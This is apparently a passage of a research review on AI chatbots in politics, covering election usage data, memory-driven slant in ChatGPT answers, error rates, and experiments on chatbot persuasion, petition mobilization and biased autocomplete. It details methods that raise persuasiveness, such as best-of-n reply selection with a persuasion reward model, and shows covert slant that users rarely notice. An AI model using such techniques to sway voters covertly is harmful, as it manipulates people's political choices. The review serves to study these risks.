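Elections increase political use. Eight of the states that held congressional primaries in May had enough political conversations for Anthropic to publish figures for both April and May. In those states, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations to 0.5%, while its share barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Free Systems estimated that a primary raises the share by about 0.1 percentage points, half the size of the fall in tax questions after the April filing deadline. Eight states is a small sample, but only two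 of 210 topics rose more than politics in those states relative to the others, so chance probably doesn't explain the increase.

The increase before a general election is much larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the September share. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reproduces Anthropic's earlier estimate that election-related activity made up just over 1% of use in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. That estimate covered all of Anthropic's products, including the version that programmers build into other software, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much consumer use has grown.

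Most people who brought up the midterms with Anthropic's chatbot wanted facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Users were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in other contests. Voters often know little about such races and measures and may find little news coverage of them, so they have fewer other sources to weigh against a chatbot's answer. If chatbots change any election results, they are more likely to do so in a race for county judge than in a Senate race.

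These records all come from Claude. According to Gottfried and colleagues, at most about a tenth of American adults use Claude, while 44% use ChatGPT. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, which draws on a commercial panel of users of several chatbots, estimates that 70% to 85% of people who asked about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. It counted about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats in August, and about 40,000 about the midterms. People who choose Claude may use it more for work and less for politics than people who choose ChatGPT, and the Claude figures don't show whether they do.

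### How a small share of conversations can involve many people

Because surveys count people while usage records count conversations, a kind of conversation that is rare in the records can still be one that a large share of users have had at least once, if each of them has many conversations.

Suppose that half of adults use chatbots, that each user has 200 conversations over a campaign, and that 0.51% of conversations concern the election. The average user then has one such conversation. If every user is equally likely to raise the subject, the share who raise it at least once is

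1 − (1 − 0.0051)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64% of users and 32% of all adults. But interest in politics is uneven. If one-fifth of users account for all the election conversations, with about five each, then only 10% of adults have had one. Both results come from the same usage record, and they cover most of the distance between the two surveys. (The 200 conversations are invented, and a lower number would reduce the first result.)

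Requests for voting advice are rare whether counted by conversation or by user. If they make up 0.01% of conversations and each user has 200 conversations, there would be one request for every 50 users.

The share of conversations that involve politics limits how often a slanted answer can reach the average user. Velez and colleagues found that even a chatbot instructed to raise one policy whenever it fit naturally into the conversation never raised it with 40% of its users over eight weeks. But a small share of a very large total is still a lot of conversations. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* notes that Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds, which did little to reassure people who thought that 6% could affect an election.

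### What ChatGPT tells people whose politics it may have inferred

Audits usually question a model that has no information about the user, whereas ChatGPT's memory may draw on years of conversations about a job, a church or a sick parent. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied the effect of memory by giving ChatGPT invented political personas, while the Princeton group used real accounts.

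From October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention. The researchers did not give ChatGPT this information, so it could infer a participant's politics only from its own records. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their accounts and recorded the answers. They could read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing.

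Political scientists chose the questions, which covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. In one question, a Texan who cares most about the cost of living asks whom to support for the Senate.

The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so a single answer from each setting would differ even if memory had no effect. The second answer in each setting shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation:

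memory effect = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting.

For example, if two answers in the same setting typically differed by 0.5 points in slant and two answers in different settings differed by 0.6, memory would account for only 0.1 points.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which ones used memory. AI judges can misplace the political centre, but that matters less here than in most audits, because a judge that scores every answer half a point too far to the right still measures the difference between two answers correctly.

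The memory effect was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and was largest for questions about the news. With memory on, answers also moved slightly (0.10 SD) toward the participant's own party. The evidence that memory changes the slant is strong, since a gap this large would turn up less than once in 1,000 such studies if memory had no effect. The evidence that answers move toward the participant's party is weaker, since chance alone would produce a shift that large in up to one in 20 studies.

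The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. In one unusual case, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, but with memory on, an answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. The project found no substantial differences in the sources ChatGPT cited or in its tone, and suggests that the slant comes from which points an answer emphasizes. That would make it hard for users to notice, especially since they normally see only one version.

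The project describes personalized answers as containing "more partisan slant", which slightly overstates what its main measure shows. The 0.12 SD result shows that memory changes an answer's slant, but the change can be toward the centre. For example, an Ohio Republican who cared most about the price of prescription drugs asked about the Senate race. The answer leaned Democratic (−1.5) with memory off and was neutral with memory on, so it moved toward the user's party by becoming more balanced.

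The effect is also small compared with the shifts that *Framing the Narrative* found when users declared their ideology. The models and scoring differ, but real accounts probably also contain weaker political cues than a declaration does. The Princeton figure may still understate the total effect of personalization, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

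These results are preliminary. The researchers published them within a week of the election, plan more experiments, and warn that the numbers may change as they refine the method. The participants had also agreed to let researchers record answers from their own accounts. People who declined may have had more revealing histories, in which case the true effect is larger, or they may use ChatGPT less and have given it less information about themselves. Because the researchers wrote the questions, the audit measures what ChatGPT would tell these users if they asked, but not how many would have asked or whether an answer changed anyone's mind.

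### How often election answers are wrong

In Forum AI's test of four chatbots, which Bloomberg Government covered in May 2026, nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error. That figure counts answers, not individual claims, so a chatbot could get most claims right and still have this error rate. For example, if each answer makes 20 claims and each claim has a 97.8% chance of being correct, about 36% of answers will contain an error. But a voter can't tell which claim is wrong, and the error may be in the election date.

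The nonprofit States United Democracy Center tested how AI services answer practical questions that voters often ask about registration, polling places, election dates, mail voting and candidates. CyberScoop reports that users in six swing states collected nearly 1,000 answers from the free version of ChatGPT and the AI built into Google Search, in two rounds in 2025 and 2026. Some of the Google accounts had a history of visiting websites that cast doubt on elections, and others used private browsing with no history. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy had improved but that answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. The two services sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. An answer that gives the right election date but leaves out the registration deadline can be as harmful as a false one.

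Harder tasks produce more serious mistakes. In October 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides, and they sometimes invented races or misidentified candidates, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. A guide to a whole ballot has to cover local contests, which may have little information online. Claude's users most often wanted help deciding how to vote in these same contests.

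Metaxa and Engler cite two earlier tests of chatbots on general news questions. In late 2025, NewsGuard asked ten leading models about false claims from the news, and the models affirmed the claims 35% of the time. NewsGuard chose questions meant to draw out errors, so the rate for everyday questions should be lower. Earlier that year, the BBC gave four chatbots its own news articles and asked about them, and 19% of the answers introduced factual errors. Because the chatbots had the articles, bad search results can't explain those errors. Both tests are more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

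Companies' own tests mostly don't measure accuracy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave two Claude models 600 election requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and reported that they responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. An appropriate response to a legitimate request could still contain a wrong date. Anthropic also checked that the models searched the web for election news, but a search can return partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. When users ask about registration, polling places or election dates, Claude's app also shows a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service, so they don't have to rely on the model's answer.

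Error rates may also be higher for some voters than for the people who run the tests. Metaxa and Engler cite research showing that models give less accurate information to people with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. A tester who types in fluent English would miss those errors.

### AI summaries in search results

Many people who get political information from AI have never asked a chatbot for it. Someone who types a candidate's name into Google may see an AI summary above the links, and that summary won't appear in any chatbot's usage records. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites an earlier Pew survey in which 65% of Americans said they saw these summaries at least sometimes, well above the share who use chatbots.

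Outsiders know much less about what these readers see. Google's ATLAS report covers how people use Gemini, but its categories are too broad to isolate political use, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. Google's AI Overviews disappear when the user closes the page, as Metaxa and Engler point out, so even volunteers have no history to share. A browser extension like the one in the Princeton audit could record the summaries as they appear, but only for people who agree to install it.

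## Survey experiments: chatbots instructed to persuade

Few chatbot conversations concern politics, and in most of those the chatbot isn't trying to persuade the user. To measure how much a chatbot could change people's opinions if instructed to, researchers pay participants to discuss a political question with one. Nearly all of these experiments find that a single conversation changes the views people report. The findings conflict on what makes a chatbot persuasive and on whether giving it information about the user helps.

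### The standard design

Each participant first rates a political statement, for example on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Software then assigns the participant at random either to a chatbot with instructions to argue for one side or to a control group, which might chat about something neutral or watch an unrelated video. Everyone then rates the statement again, and

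effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

If the two groups finish at 58 and 49, the effect is 9 points. The first rating makes this estimate more precise by letting researchers compare people who started with similar views. It also shows who initially disagreed with the chatbot.

Differences in design and measurement can make the effects from different studies look further apart than they are. Some researchers always have the chatbot argue against the participant's view. Others assign the chatbot a side regardless of that view, so some participants already agree with it, and a person who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points. Studies also differ in whether they report the average shift on a scale or the change in the share of people who support something. A modest average shift can move many people from opposing a proposal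 to supporting it. Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, which they estimate would change the vote on the proposal by 21 percentage points.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest study of this kind. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The average effect was 9.4 points on the 100-point scale, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message by the same model.

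The researchers then varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Effect before the change, in points | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
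| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The third and fourth rows describe a form of post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the model rated most persuasive. A simpler method, fine-tuning a model on the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, made the chatbot barely more persuasive.

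Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27% (from 8.3 to 10.6 points). Bigger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same chat training, but size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. For example, the newer of the two GPT-4o versions was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is thought to be considerably larger.

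Persuasiveness doesn't depend mainly on a model's size, so the most persuasive chatbots won't necessarily belong to a few rich companies. In the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough for modest hardware rose from about 6 points to 9 once it could choose among its replies, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could do the same without a large company's permission or safeguards. A large company can also gain more from changing a model's post-training than from making the model much bigger, and outsiders can't see what it changed.

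### More facts, and more false ones

Each participant's chatbot followed one of eight sets of instructions. The most successful set told the model to supply facts and evidence. Storytelling and other psychological techniques did less well. Two of them, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (which relies on a sympathetic exchange of personal experiences), did worse than simply telling the model to "Be as persuasive as you can."

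Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to information density, their term for the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among companies' own models.

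The evidence for this mechanism is strong but indirect. The researchers randomized the instructions, and instructions to use evidence may change a chatbot's tone and structure as well as the number of claims it makes. To isolate the effect of the claims, an experiment would have to vary their number while keeping the rest of the conversation the same, which is hard when a model writes its own replies.

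The team also checked 466,769 claims for accuracy, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. Accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o became more persuasive, but the share of its claims rated accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. The older version was accurate more often but less persuasive. Choosing the most persuasive replies also lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

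The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, even though an invented statistic can fit an argument better than a real one. Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary instruction to use information. False claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors probably arise because a model pressed for 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of well-established ones and starts to guess, though the study didn't test that explanation.

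The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training, instructions and personal information. The effect would rise to 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. A person would therefore hear nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five, and could come away believing more of both.

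### Voters in three countries

People may be easier to persuade about an obscure policy than about a presidential candidate. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real campaigns in a *Nature* study published alongside the *Science* paper. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, describes the American experiment. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

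Support for the candidate the chatbot promoted rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. These shifts are small compared with those in the *Science* study, but large for a presidential race. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

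The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that short chats moved potential voters in all three countries toward the candidate they liked less. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality, and supplying facts was again among the best predictors of persuasion.

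The effects were largest for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, where opinions moved by more than 10 points. Many Massachusetts voters had probably heard few arguments about psychedelics, while Americans had been hearing about Trump for years. Earlier campaign research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues also finds that information moves voters more when they know less about the candidate. Ballot measures are also among the contests Claude's users most often wanted advice on.

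In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, Nature Asia reports. They did so despite instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have uneven information about the two sides. If pre-training text contains fewer well-sourced arguments for conservative candidates, a model will make more unsupported claims when arguing for them. A left-leaning fact-checker could also account for part of the gap, just as a judge's leanings can distort an audit of political slant. A voter who asks for the best argument for a right-leaning candidate may still get a less reliable one.

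### Tailoring arguments to the person

Campaigns have tried for years to tailor messages to voters, and a chatbot could do this for every voter at almost no cost. Two 2025 experiments with GPT-4 reached opposite conclusions about whether such tailoring works.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in timed debates with openings, rebuttals and conclusions. Each participant defended an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, without being told which. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it. This means that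 when one of these two opponents was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a person, and human debaters did not become more persuasive when they had it.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of persuasion in two experiments, one on immigration and one on politics in the classroom. About 3,700 Americans each received one of four treatments from GPT-4: a generic message, a message tailored to their background and views, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out their own doubts. Nearly all the treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations did better than the generic message. Even participants who moved closer to their opponents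 on immigration did not generally come to see them as more reasonable.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' 81% compares personalized GPT-4 with an ordinary human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the effect of that information. The odds then rise by only about half, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The debate format also matters, because people who had to defend a side tended to become more attached to it in every condition except the one with personalized GPT-4. Part of personalized GPT-4's advantage was that it prevented this. And since GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences per stage, choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it would in a longer conversation.

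Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences between treatments of about 1.5 to 2 points or more. The *Science* study, with twenty times as many participants, found that personalization added 0.43 points, and never more than 1 point with any of three methods. The smaller study could not have reliably detected an advantage that small. This limit may also explain why Argyle and colleagues found no benefit from conversation. If conversation increases the effect by half, as it did with GPT-4.5, an effect of 2.5 to 4 points grows by only 1.3 to 2 points.

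Personalization therefore seems to help a little. It might help more if, instead of a list of demographic facts, the model had richer information, such as years of conversations in a chatbot's memory, but none of these experiments gave a model anything like that.

### Newer models

The newest model in the *Science* study, a version of GPT-4o, dates from March 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. There were two issues, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. In the first of its two experiments, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, and the researchers estimated 5.9 for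 a campaign advertisement, based on an earlier experiment. (These are shares of people, not points on the scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used.)

The second experiment, in November 2025, used the newest models and always had them argue against the participant's view. It also retested the effect of instructing the models to use information.

| Model | Effect with plain instructions | Effect with instructions to use information |
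|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

(Effects are in percentage points.)

Claude models were the most persuasive overall, in both experiments and on both issues. Grok was usually the least persuasive, though it slightly outperformed GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage in the first experiment. Surprisingly, GPT-5 lost almost half its persuasive effect when told to concentrate on information. This is unlikely to be a fluke, because GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller loss in the first experiment with the wording Hackenburg and colleagues had used. The link between information density and persuasion therefore does not hold for every model.

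To look for an explanation, Chen, Kalla and Le had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable link to opinion change. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link, and GPT-5 with plain instructions did this unusually often. But the chatbots chose their own strategies, and one may suggest calling a representative because the user has already started to agree.

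All four models moved people more when they argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one. Claude's effects were 26.2 and 11.8 points, respectively. Because each chatbot opposed the participant's initial view, conservatives heard the liberal case and liberals heard the conservative case. The gap could mean that the models argue better for liberal policies or that the conservatives who take paid online surveys are easier to persuade, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

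### From opinions to petitions

Most campaigns want people to act, but changing a rating on a survey commits participants to nothing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to ask British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization.

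A seven-minute persuasive conversation with a chatbot raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Participants also gave slightly more money to the organizations behind the petitions, an increase of about 8 pence each in the first experiment. Signing a petition is a small commitment, but it is harder to dismiss as an attempt to please the researchers than a survey answer is.

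The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how to act produced more signatures (21.2), and letting the model combine all the strategies produced the most (23.7). The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But they still showed a very strong link between how much people said they had learned and how much their attitudes changed (0.87 and 0.85), and no such link between reported learning and signing.

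The most likely explanation is that the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. A chatbot that changes nobody's mind could still affect politics by getting one side's supporters to act, and an experiment that measures only opinions would not detect this effect.

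### Warning people about a partisan chatbot

Participants in most of these experiments have no strong view of the chatbot's politics, but people may form one as politicians accuse AI companies of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such accusations on 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, had three turns to talk each person out of the belief.

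Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems in general can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and half of these saw a "heavy" version that added true details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In that version, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Biden's re-election, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

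Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 after the heavy one, so these warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Both reduced it more than the general warning did. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% reversed their position without a warning and 22% did after the heavy one. People who read the heavy warning wrote more and argued back more, so they were not ignoring the chatbot.

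Most of the effect remained despite the heavy warning, though the true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28%. Everyone in the analysis had just endorsed the belief they discussed with the chatbot, and some people endorse a statement less firmly the second time they are asked, regardless of what happens in between. If this accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the conversation itself accounted for 1.00, and the heavy warning reduced that by 0.34, or 34%.

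A warning of this kind protects people from a slanted chatbot, but here it also made them less willing to accept a correction that most economists would endorse. Politicians who want their supporters to distrust a chatbot will not need to invent anything, because the researchers made the same company look Democratic or Republican using only true facts.

### What a paid conversation leaves out

The researchers paid participants for their attention. In the *Science* study, people could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they continued for seven on average. This suggests that many found the conversation interesting once it had started, but not that they would have started it unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to engage perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion outside the laboratory, because the long, fact-filled conversations that work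 best also demand the most effort. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 1 percentage point for eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use, compared with 21 points for their single open conversation.

The researchers also chose the topic. In ordinary use, people who bring up immigration with a chatbot already care about it, and they may have firmer opinions than people randomly assigned to discuss it. Vargiu and Nai also point out that real campaigns surround voters with competing messages, which voters can ignore. Nobody in these experiments talked with a second chatbot that argued for the other side.

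Most of the effects were measured within minutes of the conversation. The share that lasted varied across the follow-ups. It was about a third after a month in the American election experiment, 36% to 42% after a month in the *Science* study, and just under 60% after five weeks in Chen and colleagues' earlier test. By the middle estimate, a 9-point shift would shrink to between 3 and 4 points in a month, even without an opposing campaign.

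Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Some may have been wary, and others may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Politeness alone is unlikely to explain a change that lasts a month, but it could inflate the change measured immediately.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if effects are smaller outside a survey, the model or technique that persuades best in an experiment should also persuade best elsewhere. Earlier research comparing paid online samples with representative ones supports this for attitudes. It may not hold for actions, because in the petition experiments the most effective technique for changing minds was the least effective at getting signatures.

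## Experiments on writing suggestions and factual summaries

A model can also influence people who never asked for its opinion, such as those writing a post with autocomplete, looking up a 1919 strike, or getting help with a budget. In experiments on these tasks, participants' views usually moved toward the model's slant, and many didn't notice that the model was slanted.

### Biased autocomplete

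*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) started the research on autocomplete and opinions about public issues. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. When they paused, about two-thirds of them saw suggestions from GPT-3, which they could accept with the tab key. Hidden instructions told the model to explain why social media is good for some of these participants and why it is bad for the others. Autocomplete tends to continue the writer's own argument, so the researchers also inserted an instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

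Participants whose assistant made suggestions favourable to social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. On average, opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in the direction of the assistant's suggestions.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A second group wrote unaided, and a third read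 a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. The final survey included questions on unrelated issues to disguise its purpose.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 provided suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view", which the model continued by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's answers before and after. Opinions did not shift in the group that wrote without suggestions.

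People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. This difference is more than a tenth of the scale's length, about the same shift as one conversation with a chatbot that argues openly produces, although the topics and questions differ. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the essays shifted as well.

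About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, only 30% of those who disagreed with the slant noticed it, compared with 10% of those who agreed.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. The experiments don't show that autocomplete could do this, because they measured opinions soon after a single essay and nobody checked whether the shift lasted.

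### Why a suggestion might change the writer's mind

Sterling Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, they may infer their opinion from what they wrote, or writing with the assistant may bring one side's arguments to mind more easily. Unlike the first two explanations, the third doesn't require the writer to have expressed the view, only to have thought about it.

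The autocomplete shifted people's views more than the fixed list of arguments did, although both presented the AI's case, which suggests that the act of writing matters. But participants saw the list once, before they started, while new suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, so repetition and timing could explain some of the difference. A better comparison would show the same suggestions at the same moments without letting writers insert them.

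Another result seems to count against the first two explanations. About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions still ended up closer to the AI's. These people were not a random group, but that probably doesn't explain the shift, because anyone who rejected every argument for standardized testing was, if anything, likely to have disliked it from the start.

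They may still have used the AI's ideas. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the keystroke records of 1,291 participants from the 2023 experiment and interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as bullying or addiction, quadrupled the odds that a writer would cover it and raised the odds of covering it in words the writer had typed unaided by 65%. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one interviewee said. Another disliked the assistant's praise of social media and wrote rebuttals, so the assistant still influenced which points the essay discussed.

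The figures for individual topics probably overstate the assistant's influence, because someone who is already writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. So the assistant changed what people wrote about, and someone who has just written about addiction may well judge social media more harshly.

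People can also change their views without writing anything. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues. Compared with a page that had no AI summary, a summary stressing benefits made attitudes 0.25 SD more favourable, and one stressing harms made them 0.27 SD less favourable. Only the summaries about harms detectably changed support for related policies. These shifts are at least as large as those in the 2023 writing experiment, although writing may still strengthen the effect.

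### Slant in factual summaries

Xu and colleagues tested summaries that were meant to take a side. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether an ordinary summary could also change opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 campaign by students in the Third World Liberation Front for university courses on the histories of people of colour.

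Each participant read either Wikipedia's account of both events or one of three summaries written by GPT-4o. For the default summary, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions from survey data and had it write from that perspective. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should promote social justice.

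| Text | Average opinion, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal prompt | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative prompt | 3.36 | −0.11 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.)

The default summary had an effect of 0.14 SD, about half that of the deliberately liberal one, but this result is fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, they detected no effect of the default summary in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that it had none. The evidence for an effect of the liberal summaries is much stronger, as they moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative summaries detectably moved only conservative readers. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's own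 leaning may have worked against the conservative prompt.

Wikipedia is only a reference point in this experiment, because everyone read something before answering. If people who had read nothing would have averaged 3.57, then the default AI summary had no effect on the average, and Wikipedia made its readers more conservative. Wikipedia's editors also decide which facts to include and how to describe them. The experiment shows the effect of reading GPT-4o instead of Wikipedia, which is useful because many people are making that switch, but it can't show which text is closer to neutral.

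Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound for frequent users. That is plausible, but the participants read only two summaries. Both summaries described left-wing protests, though in a separate check, GPT-4o's default accounts of other events, including protests against unions, also leaned liberal.

A second explanation of how these tools influence people is that emphasis can change opinions without any false claims, and the experiment gives good evidence for it. An accurate account of the strike could dwell on either the workers' grievances or the disruption to the city. The summaries probably differed in tone as well as choice of facts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

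### Biased chatbots as collaborators

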